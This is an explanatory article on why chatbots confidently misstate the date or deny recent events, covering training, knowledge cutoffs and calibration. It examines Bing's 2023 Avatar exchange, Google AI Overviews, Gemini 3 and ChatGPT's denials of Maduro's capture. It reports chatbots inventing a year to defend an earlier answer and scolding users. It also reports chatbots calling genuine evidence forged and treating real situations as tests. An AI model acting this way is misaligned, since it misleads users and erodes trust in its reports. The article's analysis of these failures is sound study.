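# Chatbots that argue confidently about dates and events they cannot know

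## What a chatbot can and cannot know about today's date

In February 2023 a user asked Microsoft's new Bing chatbot where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The chatbot replied that the film was not out yet, although it had opened in December 2022. When the user objected, the chatbot said the year was 2022, blamed the user's phone for showing 2023, and asked for an apology (Pringle, 2023, *Microsoft's ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting 'unhinged' and argumentative, some users say*).

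Chatbots from several companies have since made similar errors. Some give the wrong year. Others deny widely reported events or describe events that never happened, often as confidently as they state established facts. Unlike a phone, the program behind a chatbot has no clock, so it can fail at something as simple as giving the date. Its information about the present depends on how its developer trained it and on the text it receives during the conversation.

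### How a language model writes an answer

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a text. Nearly all the probability falls on "Paris" after "The capital of France is", but it spreads over many colours after "My favourite colour is". To produce an answer, software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. The software can take the most probable token every time, but more often it uses sampling, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A token with a 30% probability then comes up in about three draws out of ten.

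Because of sampling, a chatbot can give different answers to the same question, most noticeably when it has no good grounds for any of them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though the true date is in the autumn. Each of these answers looks credible when read alone.

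The probabilities come from the model's weights, typically billions of numbers, which the developer sets in two rounds of training. In pre-training, the developer adjusts the weights using an enormous body of text so that the model gives high probability to the token that comes next. The resulting base model continues documents but has no particular habit of answering questions. In post-training, the developer uses example conversations and rated answers to turn the base model into an assistant. Anthropic (2026) describes the same two steps for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5.

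A chatbot's habit of naming one definite year comes from post-training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of OLMo 2, a model whose developers publish its training data. It asked for the current year in ten phrasings, written as passages to continue for the base models and as instructions for the post-trained ones. The pre-training text ran to December 2023, yet at the end of pre-training the answers averaged 2011 for the smaller model and 2016 for the larger, and the models gave the year they produced a probability of only about 6%. After the first stage of post-training, every phrasing produced 2023, the most frequent year in the post-training data, with a probability roughly ten times as high.

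### Fixed weights and the knowledge cutoff

A model's weights normally stop changing when training ends, and *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that most developers version their models so that the weights stay the same after release. If someone runs such a model on the same text on the day of its release and again two years later, it computes the same probabilities both times. The passage of time doesn't affect the calculation, so any information about the present has to be in the text the model receives.

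A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contain nothing. Developers publish a cutoff for most models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives 30 April 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page gives January 2026 as the cutoff, 9 June 2026 as the release date and 9 June 2027 as the earliest possible retirement date. The gap between the end of Claude Fable 5's training data and the current date was therefore already more than four months at release, and it will be more than sixteen months by the earliest retirement date.

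Paleka and colleagues call a stated cutoff a guideline and not a guarantee, because the developer may be giving the date for only the pre-training text, while post-training data includes slightly newer material. Researchers therefore also look for a measured cutoff, the point where tests show that a model's knowledge ends.

### Three questions that look like one

The Bing exchange mixed up three questions: what today's date is, where the model's knowledge ends, and what happened in between. The conversation took place on 12 February 2023. The model's own knowledge stopped at some point in 2021, according to leaked instructions that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced in *Bing* (2023). The film opened between those dates, on 16 December 2022. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others, and each answer can come from the system prompt, post-training, web search or the user.

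A chatbot would naturally get today's date from the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation and the model processes together with everything the user types. OpenAI's (2025) documentation for the gpt-oss models shows an example with one line that gives the knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and another that gives the current date as 28 June 2025. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) has a slot that software fills with the current date and time, and instructs the model to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would when talking to someone from the date in the slot. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, the instructions for its own apps do not apply to its API, which other companies' programs use to call the model. A product built on the API may therefore contain no date unless its programmers add one.

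Post-training also supplies a year, but that year doesn't change as time passes. OLMo 2, for example, gives the year as 2023 no matter when it is asked. Web search can find a page with a recent date, which shows that today is that date or later. The user can also state the date, but the model cannot check a calendar to see whether the user is mistaken or joking.

A chatbot's sources for the date can conflict. In February 2026 a developer described a small test in the forum thread *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. The developer instructed four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. Three did, but GPT-5 mini answered 12 February, the date in a system message that OpenAI had inserted, and reported "High" confidence.

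Even without any date in the text, a model can infer from its training cutoff that today is later than the cutoff, probably by several months or more, because developers take time to release a model and then keep it in service. The year in which the training data end is a poor guess for the present year, and it gets worse the longer the model stays in use.

A model has difficulty telling where its knowledge ends, because no document in the training data is marked as one of the last. The developer can teach it the cutoff in post-training or write the cutoff into the system prompt. OpenAI added a sentence stating the cutoff to the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, an older small model. In the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a member of its staff explained that without that sentence the model "doesn't know the limit of its knowledge" and makes more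 mistakes about the preceding year.

An error in the system prompt can make a chatbot misstate its own cutoff. According to the forum report *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, GPT-5.4 gave June 2024 as its cutoff, cited its system prompt, and would not reliably state later facts. Another developer in the thread had got the same model to recount news up to June 2025 without web search. These are reports from individual users, but together they indicate that the model took its stated cutoff from the system prompt, and that this date was about a year too early.

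A chatbot with web search can also look up its training cutoff, because developers publish lists such as Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* Such a list helps only if the system prompt gives the model's name. A user could paste the list into the conversation, but few would think to.

The largest of the three questions is what happened between the cutoff and today, and the weights contain almost nothing about it. The system prompt can supply a few facts. The prompt for Claude Opus 5 includes the fact that Anthropic suspended access to two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 12 June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, along with an instruction not to deny this. Paleka and colleagues note that the prompt for an earlier Claude model, which had a cutoff of November 2024, reportedly contained a sentence stating that Donald Trump was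 president and had taken office in January 2025. Willison, discussing the same sentence in the prompt for Claude 4.6, writes that without it the model would deny that Trump was president, partly because it had learned that his claim to have won the 2020 election was false.

A developer cannot list all the world's news in this way. The general remedy is web search, which works as a tool, meaning a function that ordinary software runs when the model requests it. In the format that OpenAI documents, the system message first describes the search function. The model then generates a request in a fixed form, and the software pauses the writing, runs the search and adds the results to the text before the model continues. The search does not change the model's weights. If the model never generates a request, the reply rests on training data alone. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* states that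 search is on by default for all ChatGPT models, so in practice the question is often whether the model uses it.

The user is the last possible source of recent news. But a person who mentions last week's election may be reporting it, misremembering it or inventing it to test the chatbot, and the message can look the same in all three cases.

### Calibration

A chatbot can't answer some of these questions with certainty in a given conversation, so it matters how sure its reply sounds. A speaker is calibrated when their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time.

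The top row of the table shows a hypothetical chatbot that makes ten claims about recent events, states 90% confidence in each, and is right about six. The other rows change only the stated confidence.

| Confidence attached to each claim | True claims expected out of ten | True claims found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 6 | Overconfident by 30 percentage points |
| 60% | 6 | 6 | Calibrated |
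| 40% | 4 | 6 | Underconfident by 20 percentage points |

The chatbot in the middle row has no more information than the one in the top row, but its stated confidence better matches its accuracy. Ten claims are a small sample, but bad luck is unlikely to explain the top row's result, because a speaker who was right nine times in ten would get six or fewer out of ten only about 1.3% of the time. That figure assumes that the claims are independent. Claims about the present often are not, because a chatbot that works from the wrong year can get people's ages, the current officeholders and the latest film releases wrong together.

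The table is based on the assumption that the chatbot attaches a number to each claim. Usually it does not, and "confidence" can then mean two different things. It can mean the probability that the model assigns to a word, which users do not normally see. It can also mean the confidence expressed by the wording, as in "It is 2023", "It is probably 2023" or "I can't tell what year it is".

In the OLMo 2 experiment, both models gave 2023 for every phrasing after post-training, even though the probability of that year averaged 60.0% in the smaller model and 52.5% in the larger. Van Adrichem and colleagues always took the most probable year, so a probability of 53% produced the same output as one of 99%. Sampling would have changed the year in some runs, but the sentence around it would still have expressed no doubt.

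Precision also conveys confidence. Kalai and colleagues observe that bluffs about dates tend to be specific, such as "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". Readers take the exact day as a sign that someone looked it up. Even an explicit confidence rating, such as GPT-5 mini's "High", is text generated by the same process as the answer and may not match the model's underlying probabilities.

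The probabilities a language model assigns to its answers can be quite good. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. Kalai and colleagues attribute part of chatbots' firm tone to tests that give no credit for answering "I don't know".

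### False denial and false assertion

A false denial, one of two kinds of error about recent events, is a claim that something has not happened when it has. For example, a model's training data might end in June 2025, while a town is building a bridge that it plans to open in October. The bridge opens on time. In March 2026 a resident asks the chatbot for a walking route across it, and the chatbot replies that the bridge is still under construction and that she must be thinking of a different one.

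A false assertion is a statement that something has happened when it has not, or when the model has no way to determine whether it has. Suppose floods delayed the work and the bridge is still closed in March 2026. The resident asks the same question, and the chatbot replies that the bridge opened in October 2025 and tells her to cross it. If the work had finished on schedule, the reply would have been right by luck, but it would still count as a false assertion here because the chatbot stated a planned opening as fact.

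Both errors can come from the same gap, here the nine months for which the model has no text. The chatbot assumes either that the bridge is still in its last known state or that the last known plan was carried out. Correcting only one of these errors is risky. An instruction to accept what users say about recent events would prevent some denials but invite the chatbot to confirm inventions, while an instruction to distrust such claims could do the reverse. Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 5 addresses both errors by telling the model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about later events that it cannot verify without search. For the bridge, the chatbot would say something like: "The town planned to open it in October 2025, but my information ends before then, so please check that it is open."

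## The 2023 exchange in which Bing denied that an Avatar film was out

Bing had access to the correct date when it denied that *Avatar: The Way of Water* was out, so not knowing the date does not fully explain the error. Microsoft had launched the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It combined a search engine with a chatbot that could run searches and summarise the results. In a document from April of that year, Microsoft (2023) lists OpenAI's GPT-4 among the technologies behind the product. A tester using the name Curious_Evolver on Reddit wanted to see the film in Blackpool, England.

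### The conversation

Willison reproduces most of the conversation as text but omits a step that Pringle and Business Today's *Microsoft's new Bing powered by ChatGPT hates admitting its mistakes* (2023) include. The user first asked where "avatar" was showing, and Bing took this to mean the 2009 film. After the user typed the sequel's title, Bing replied that it was "not yet released" and was due on 16 December 2022. The release date was correct, but it had passed eight weeks earlier.

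The user asked for the date, and Bing correctly gave it as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that the film must then be out, Bing repeated its denial. It had both dates right but compared them incorrectly, saying, "Today is February 12, 2023, which is before December 16, 2022."

The user asked how 2022 could be in the future if the year was 2023. Bing agreed that it could not, and then said, "However, we are not in 2023. We are in 2022." It apologised for its earlier mistake, gave the date as 12 February 2022 and told the user to wait about ten months for the film. Bing had correctly calculated the wait from that date to the film's release on 16 December 2022, but the year was actually 2023.

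Bing then insisted, against every objection, that the year was 2022. When the user said that their phone showed 2023, Bing suggested that the phone had the wrong settings or a virus. When the user said that Bing was new and therefore mistaken, it replied, "I'm very confident that today is 2022, not 2023", and claimed to have access to "the web, the news, the calendar, and the time". It also said that it had been around since 2009, which is true of the search engine, but the chatbot was five days old.

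Bing's last few replies were mostly about the user's behaviour. It called the user "unreasonable and stubborn" and wrote, "You have not been a good user. I have been a good chatbot." When the user asked how to win back its trust, Bing offered three choices: admit the mistake and apologise, stop arguing, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". Buttons for the first two appeared on the screen.

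### Spread and authenticity

Know Your Meme dates the Reddit post, titled "the customer service of the new bing chat is amazing", to 12 February. The next day Jon Uleis shared the screenshots on Twitter, where the exchange drew more than 7.6 million views, according to Upworthy. On 15 February, Willison included it in an article about Bing's strange behaviour. Nine days later, in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, Willison (2023) reported that the article had received over a million visitors.

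Screenshots of text are easy to forge, and several news outlets added a warning. The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* notes that the newspaper could not independently verify the screenshots it describes, and Business Today did not rule out a fake. Willison wrote that the conversation looked like a prank but that he was "pretty sure" it was real. It resembled other Bing conversations people were reporting, including some from the technology writer Ben Thompson, whom Willison considers very reliable. Curious_Evolver's comment history also looked like that of an ordinary Reddit user. Evan Hubinger (2023) collected similar screenshots in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and argued that they share features of machine-written text, such as repetition, that are hard for a person to fake.

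Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher known for stopping the WannaCry cyberattack, provided stronger evidence. After seeing the Reddit post, he asked Bing about *Black Panther: Wakanda Forever*, which had opened on 11 November 2022. The Verge's *Microsoft's Bing is an emotionally manipulative liar, and people love it* (2023) reports that he recreated the conversation, and PC Gamer's *Bing's AI meltdowns make Portal's cranky GLaDOS look well adjusted* quotes his exchange. Bing denied that the film was out. When Hutchins objected that it was already 2023, Bing replied, "Today is February 14, 2022. You are a year ahead of yourself." It later called him "confused or delusional".

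Hutchins published this under his own name, and Verge staff recorded similar behaviour themselves, so Curious_Evolver probably did not forge the screenshots. Microsoft did not dispute them. When Pringle's magazine, Fortune, showed them to the company, a spokesperson said the system might make mistakes during the preview.

### Why a missing date cannot be the whole explanation

By its third reply, Bing had said that the film was not out, that it was due on 16 December 2022, and that the current date was 12 February 2023. These claims could all be true only if the studio had postponed the film. Bing could have withdrawn its denial, which would have been correct, or assumed a delay. Instead, it kept the denial and changed its claim about the current date.

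Bing probably got the correct date in its first answer from its system prompt. A user named bigeagle posted what appears to be a long version of that prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub, under the title *Sydney (Bing Search) Full Prompt Preamble*. The text contains a line for the time at the start of the conversation, filled in once with 30 October 2022 and once with 19 December 2022. The page doesn't explain how bigeagle obtained the text.

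The false dates also suggest that Bing had been given the current date. Bing told Curious_Evolver that the date was 12 February 2022 and told Hutchins that it was 14 February 2022. Only the year was wrong in the first case, and probably in the second. A chatbot with no date to work from would have been very unlikely to get the day and month right.

A language model generates each reply from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. When Bing changed the year, it had already denied twice that the film was out, and a date of February 2022 was consistent with both denials. Willison writes that Bing made up the date "to justify itself", but the transcript can't show a motive. The transcript is compatible with a general tendency to continue in line with earlier answers, which researchers have since tested in controlled experiments.

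### Where the first denial came from

Bing denied that the film was out before anyone had disputed the year, so the denial needs a separate explanation. Old training data may be the cause, since Bing's own knowledge ended in 2021 according to its leaked instructions, which use its internal codename, Sydney. Two students, Kevin Liu and Marvin von Hagen, separately got Bing to reveal its instructions. Willison prints von Hagen's version, which includes the 2021 cutoff, and Microsoft confirmed to The Verge that the rules Liu had found were genuine.

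The film's history fits this explanation. Disney set the release date of 16 December 2022 in July 2020, so a model trained on text from before the end of 2021 could have learned it. The model may not have learned the title, which the studio announced in April 2022, although BBC News had reported it in 2018 as one of several possible titles for the sequels. But the title didn't have to be in the training data, because the user had typed it and Bing only had to connect it with the next *Avatar* film.

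The other possible explanation is old web pages. The leaked rules required Bing to "always perform web searches when the user is seeking information". For most of 2022, articles about the film described its release as upcoming. If the software copied a sentence from such an article into the model's input without the article's date, the sentence would suggest that the film was not out yet.

Microsoft acknowledged similar problems in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, a post about the preview, where it reported difficulty with "very timely data like live sports scores". For questions that needed direct factual answers, it planned to give the model four times as much "grounding data", meaning source material to base an answer on. Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive who worked on Bing, wrote in a message quoted by Willison that the search results were "also sometimes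 incorrect".

A search for cinema showings in February 2023 should also have found reviews and current listings, which weakens this explanation. It's also unclear whether Bing searched at all. In other conversations, Bing displayed its queries after the words "Searching for", but Willison's excerpts from this one include no such line.

The announcement dates therefore don't show which source Bing used, because the release date was public before 2021 and the title was common on the web by the time of the conversation. Hutchins's test doesn't show it either, because *Wakanda Forever* was also a forthcoming film both in 2021 and for most of 2022. A better test would have used a film both announced and released in 2022. A model whose knowledge ended in 2021 could not have learned its release date in training, so if Bing had given the right date and still called the film unreleased, old web pages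 would have been the more likely source.

Bing had enough information to infer that the film was probably out. If the leaked prompt is accurate, the model was given the current date and a warning that its knowledge ended in 2021. Bing itself supplied the release date. A well-calibrated reply would have been something like: "The film was due to open on 16 December 2022, so it is probably out by now. I'll look for showings in Blackpool."

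### The hostile replies

Outdated information can explain why Bing was wrong about the film, but not why it scolded the user. Business Today describes another Reddit user who tried the *Avatar* question after the first post. Bing correctly gave the date as 12 February 2023. When the user pointed out that this contradicted what it had told someone else, Bing responded in much the same tone as before. It denied admitting any mistake, replied "I was right all along", and told the user to update their calendar.

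The hostility also predates the *Avatar* conversation. Fortune (2023) reports that months before, an earlier version of the chatbot told a user in India, "You are either delusional or paranoid," in a dispute over the user's idea of sharing screenshots of the chat.

Willison suspected that the system prompt was partly responsible, because it required replies to be "positive, interesting, entertaining and engaging". He suggested that Microsoft had relied on written instructions, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with human ratings of its answers. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #1*, the writer Gwern Branwen similarly proposed that Bing ran on a version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had prepared in a hurry using sample dialogues, without the training on human ratings. Microsoft's April document supports the claim that Bing ran on GPT-4, but the rest is inferred from the chatbot's behaviour.

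Microsoft's explanation was that the model sometimes copied the tone of the person talking to it. Parakhin added that if a user wrote rude or strange messages for several turns, the model could mix up who had said what and start predicting the user's next message instead of answering.

The *Avatar* transcript only partly fits this. The user was persistent but polite, and at one point wrote, "i have had a good intention towards you at all times". Bing had little rudeness to copy, but it did copy the user's words. After the user wrote "you are wrong trust me on this one", Bing's next reply included "Trust me on this one."

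Later the user offered reasons to believe that the year was 2022, presumably meaning 2023. Taken literally, the offer supported Bing's own claim, but Bing refused it and called the user "wrong, confused, and rude". By then Bing seems to have been continuing the quarrel more than addressing the date. This roughly fits Parakhin's explanation, since a model that predicts the next line of an argument will usually produce more argument.

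### Microsoft's limits on conversation length

In its first-week post, Microsoft wrote that Bing could become repetitive, or give unhelpful replies in the wrong tone, in sessions of 15 or more questions. It then limited users to five turns (a question and a reply) per session and 50 per day, explaining in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that "very long chat sessions can confuse the underlying chat model". Willison noted the new limits on 17 February. Microsoft soon announced an increase to six turns per session and 60 per day, as quoted in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

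Bing's factual errors in the *Avatar* exchange came too early for the conversation's length to explain them. According to the published messages, Bing denied the film's release in its second reply, made the impossible comparison of dates in its fourth and changed the year in its fifth. The whole conversation lasted about 13 exchanges. A five-turn limit would have prevented the remarks about the phone and the demand for an apology, but not the three factual errors.

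Mowshowitz quotes a similar criticism from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, who called it "disingenuous" of Microsoft to suggest that Bing's failures were "just a matter of tone". Tone did matter in one respect, because users could have discounted a tentative error more easily. Parakhin acknowledged this in comments on Bing's invented answers. He wrote that it was possible to suppress them, but the result was "super-boring", with Bing answering "I don't know" all the time. He thought Bing needed a less confident tone for uncertain answers.

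There is little evidence that Microsoft fixed the date error. By 14 February, according to Business Today, a Twitter user had reported that the problem was gone and posted a screenshot of Bing apologising. One good answer is weak evidence of a fix, because random sampling makes a chatbot's answers vary and, as The Verge observed, Microsoft seemed to be updating Bing continually. In March, OnMSFT reported that users had found Bing could still get confused about dates.

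### What one transcript can establish

The transcript, if genuine, shows that a chatbot with web search and the correct date could deny that a film was out and then change the year it gave to support that denial. It does not show how often this happened. People share conversations because they are unusual, and *Bing Unbound* (2023), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that most commentary concerns relatively rare failures. Microsoft reported that 71% of the ratings on Bing's AI-powered answers were positive, but that figure measures users' approval, not the accuracy of dates.

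A viral post is weak evidence of how often a chatbot makes an error. Suppose 100,000 testers each asked Bing about a recent film. If it made this error once in 10,000 conversations, about ten people would see it, and one of them could write the post that became famous. If it made the error in one conversation out of five, about 20,000 people would see it, but the public might still hear mainly about the funniest case.

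Hutchins's success in getting the error is some evidence that it wasn't very rare. If he tried ten times, he would have had about a 0.1% chance of seeing it at least once at a rate of one in 10,000, and about an 89% chance at a rate of one in five. But it isn't known how many times he tried. It also isn't known how many other people tried the same thing and got an ordinary answer, because people who receive correct showtimes have little reason to post a screenshot.

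The transcript is also not enough to determine the cause, because several possible causes were present at once. To separate them, a researcher would have to ask the same model the same question many times, changing one condition at a time: whether the prompt included the date, whether search was on, and whether Bing's first denial stayed in the conversation. Outsiders could not run that experiment on Bing in February 2023 because they did not control its system prompt and Microsoft was changing the product from day to day.

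## Later exchanges, from Google's wrong year to Gemini 3 and the capture of Maduro

The viral exchanges after Bing's were not controlled experiments either, but some include details that the *Avatar* transcript lacks. These details help separate causes that were hard to tell apart in Bing's case. In one exchange, the user discovered partway through that web search was off and turned it on. In another, a journalist asked several chatbots about the same event on the morning it happened. Some users could also read a reasoning trace, the text that a model writes before its answer.

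### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are language-model summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. In late May 2025 a Reddit user asked Google whether it was 2025, and the overview answered that it was 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) reports that the site's staff tried the same query and also got a wrong answer. Futurism's *What Year Is It?* (2025) quotes one version: "No, it is not 2025." Like Bing's, the Reddit user's answer had the right day and month but the wrong year. The question "What year is it?" produced no overview, only an ordinary search snippet with the correct year.

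On Thursday 29 May, Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected more examples. One overview said both that it was 2025 and that it was not. Another cited "a calendar" for the claim that it was 28 May 2024. When the site asked whether it was Tuesday, the overview replied that it was Wednesday 29 May and that Tuesday had been the day before.

Those weekdays are wrong for 2025 but right for 2024, when 29 May fell on a Wednesday. The wrong weekday and the wrong year may therefore be the same error, in which the model combined the current day and month with the 2024 calendar. It could have taken the year from its training data or an old web page, and the screenshots don't show which. The error was inconsistent, since the overview for "Is it Friday?" correctly put Friday on the next day.

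On 30 May a Google spokesperson told Android Authority that the "vast majority" of overviews were helpful and factual, and that the company was working on an update for this type of issue. By then the overview gave the right year. According to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025), users also no longer had to click to see a warning about possible mistakes.

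TechRadar's *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes* (2025) found that the fix worked most of the time. Its reporter suspected a manual correction, because the overview now began, "Yes, according to the provided information, the current year is 2025". That wording would make sense if Google's software had started adding the date to the model's input.

The following January, AI Overviews made an error that a missing date cannot explain, since it stated the current year correctly. Landymore (2026), in *Google's AI Insists That Next Year Is Not 2027*, describes asking Google "is 2027 next year". The overview replied that 2027 was "two years away from the current year (2026)", that next year was 2028, and that 2027 came after 2028. Reddit posts showed that the error had lasted for more than a week, and Landymore's article includes no comment from Google.

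ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet 4.5 first made the same mistake, then corrected it. Claude said no, gave the date as 15 January 2026, worked out that next year would be 2027, and withdrew its first answer. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, also said no and then apologised. Gemini 3 answered correctly from the start.

A model writes one token at a time, so a model that begins with "No" has answered before writing out any arithmetic. Text from 2025 may have made "No" more likely, because "2027 is two years away" was true throughout that year. But the sum required no knowledge of recent events, and telling the model that it was 2026 would not have helped, because its answer already included that fact.

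### Gemini 3 and Andrej Karpathy

Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, had early access. In a post that *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* quotes at length, he wrote that Gemini would not accept that it was 2025 and accused him of trying to trick it.

Karpathy showed Gemini 3 news articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025. Gemini replied that he had produced them with generative AI, and listed the "dead giveaways". It also pointed to tiny details in Google Image Search thumbnails as signs of forgery. Karpathy then realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. When he turned it on, the model ran a search and accepted that it was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) adds that the model apologised, and that its pre-training data ran only through 2024.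 The summary includes no response from Google.

The exchange is close to a before-and-after test, since the model and the conversation stayed the same while search was switched on. This suggests a lack of current information caused the error, or at least kept it going. Karpathy offered another possible cause, that he was using an early version with "a stale system prompt". If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini was partly following its instructions.

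Users do forge screenshots to test chatbots, so Gemini had some reason to rely on its own search tool more than on a stranger's pictures. That risk would have justified saying that it could not verify the evidence, but not claiming to see signs of forgery in genuine images.

An earlier model, Gemini 2.5, had made a similar error in April 2025. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, describes how the model attributed timestamps from 2025 to a probable fault in the computer's clock while a user was working on a script. The user told it that the date was 3 April 2025. Gemini's reasoning trace then listed four explanations: the user had made a typing error, was mistaken about the year, was testing the model, or had a computer set to the wrong date. The list did not include the possibility that a year might have passed since the model's training data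 ended. Gemini replied that the date was 3 April 2024, "according to my internal system clock".

Another participant explained that the model has tools such as search on Gemini's consumer website, but has none in AI Studio, Google's site for developers, unless the user turns them on. A second user had found that the website gave the right date while AI Studio did not. One participant described a model that kept attributing a fault in Windows software to a wrong date, so the user wasted time looking for a clock problem that did not exist.

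### What the reasoning traces show

The traces in *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025), by the newsletter writer Alice Blair, suggest that Gemini 3 needed more than the correct date, though Karpathy's experience might imply otherwise. Blair asked Gemini to edit an issue about recent AI news. The system prompt gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its trace, Gemini repeated the date but called it the prompt's "implied future date" and described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario". It placed GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, in an "imagined future". Its reply contained ordinary editing suggestions and no hint that it had treated the news as fiction.

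*Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* collects similar reports. One user said Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a code editor, and sometimes doubted web search results too. Blair reported that the model would search for clues about whether it was in a simulation and often treat the results as evidence that it was.

This continued into 2026. In traces from that February, Gemini 3 had the date and current search results but still described the news as satire, an alternate reality or a test. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable. In the forum thread *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* (2026), a website owner reports that Gemini, running in Google's coding tool Antigravity, offered to add references to some statements about a war but supplied only dead links. It then explained why it had taken 2026 to be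 in the future. The consumer version of Gemini gave the same person several good, current links.

Blair's explanation is that Google used too much reinforcement learning on tests. Test questions often describe invented situations, so a model rewarded on thousands of them could learn to treat anything surprising as another test. Blair suspects that the habit also raised Gemini's scores, which would have given Google little reason to remove it. A simpler explanation is the training data. In text written before 2025, a document dated November 2025 is nearly always a forecast or fiction, and the model may have carried that pattern over to real news. Others have suggested a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page or file. Such training teaches a model to distrust strange content in its input.

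One of Blair's results favours the first explanation. During a casual coding task unrelated to recent events, Gemini put the chance that it was being evaluated at between 10% and 65%. However, Blair had asked for that number, and the question may have made a test seem more likely.

The traces don't show which of these explanations is right. Blair calls them "lightly summarized", so users see a reworded version, and a phrase like "purely fictional" could be stronger or weaker than the original. Even a complete trace is text the model generated, not a log of its computation. The Gemini 2.5 trace describes the model checking its "internal clock", but the model has no clock, so a trace can describe a step that never took place.

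A doubt in a trace may also have no effect on the answer, as seems to have happened with Blair's newsletter. To test this, a researcher would have to change the date in the prompt, or delete the doubtful passage, and see whether the answers changed. The traces are better evidence that Gemini 3 received the correct date, since it repeated it, and still wrote about that date as hypothetical.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

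On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several chatbots about it. *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) quotes their replies. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen", and attributed his confusion to "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation". Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also denied the capture and suggested he had seen misinformation. Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this error.

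Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026) calls Perplexity's answer technically accurate because it described Maduro as president "as of late 2025". That is too generous, because the date qualified only one clause, and the answer also included the false, unqualified claim that no invasion had led to Maduro's capture.

Wired described the errors as "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff, which was September 2024 for the version of ChatGPT it used. The Tow Center, the Columbia University research group that wrote the review's article, disagreed. Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT had failed to search the first time.

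Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbot companies use automated systems to decide whether each question warrants a search. The companies do not publish how these systems work. Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the company's system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center takes this to mean that Perplexity gave the question fewer resources and so may have answered from old data. The Tow Center's article includes no explanation from OpenAI.

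A couple of hours later, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, found that ChatGPT no longer made the error, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had patched it. *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026), a Republic World article published on 5 January, describes a test suggesting that any patch was incomplete. ChatGPT first drew on news reports of the capture but treated them as speculation. When the reporter asked whether the capture was legal, it said that Donald Trump was not the sitting president and called the event fictitious. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture.

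A product that decides question by question whether to search could easily produce this mixture. A question about international law may look like one that training data can answer, even when it depends on that week's news. This account fits the Tow Center's explanation better than a general lack of knowledge does, although OpenAI may have fixed the answer to Barrett's particular question.

The Tow Center argues that such errors are a product defect, because companies advertise their chatbots' access to current information. Wired advises users to remember that chatbots may be out of date, but this leaves the problem with users, who can't control when a chatbot searches.

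ChatGPT could still deny the capture three months later. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces an April 2026 conversation in which the blog's writer said that the world's media had reported the capture. ChatGPT answered that an event of that size would have left "a massive, undeniable trail". When the writer listed eight sources, including CNN, Al Jazeera and the Library of Congress, ChatGPT suggested that the list might come from faulty search results, fabricated screenshots or vandalised Wikipedia pages.

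Missing coverage is not evidence against an event said to have happened after a model's training cutoff. If the training data end before January 2026, they contain no report of the capture whether or not it took place, so the absence should not change the probability. ChatGPT still had reason to doubt the claim, because such captures are rare, and some reason to believe it, because the user named eight sources. The user had not supplied the sources' articles, so ChatGPT could reasonably have remained unsure, but it had no good grounds for certainty.

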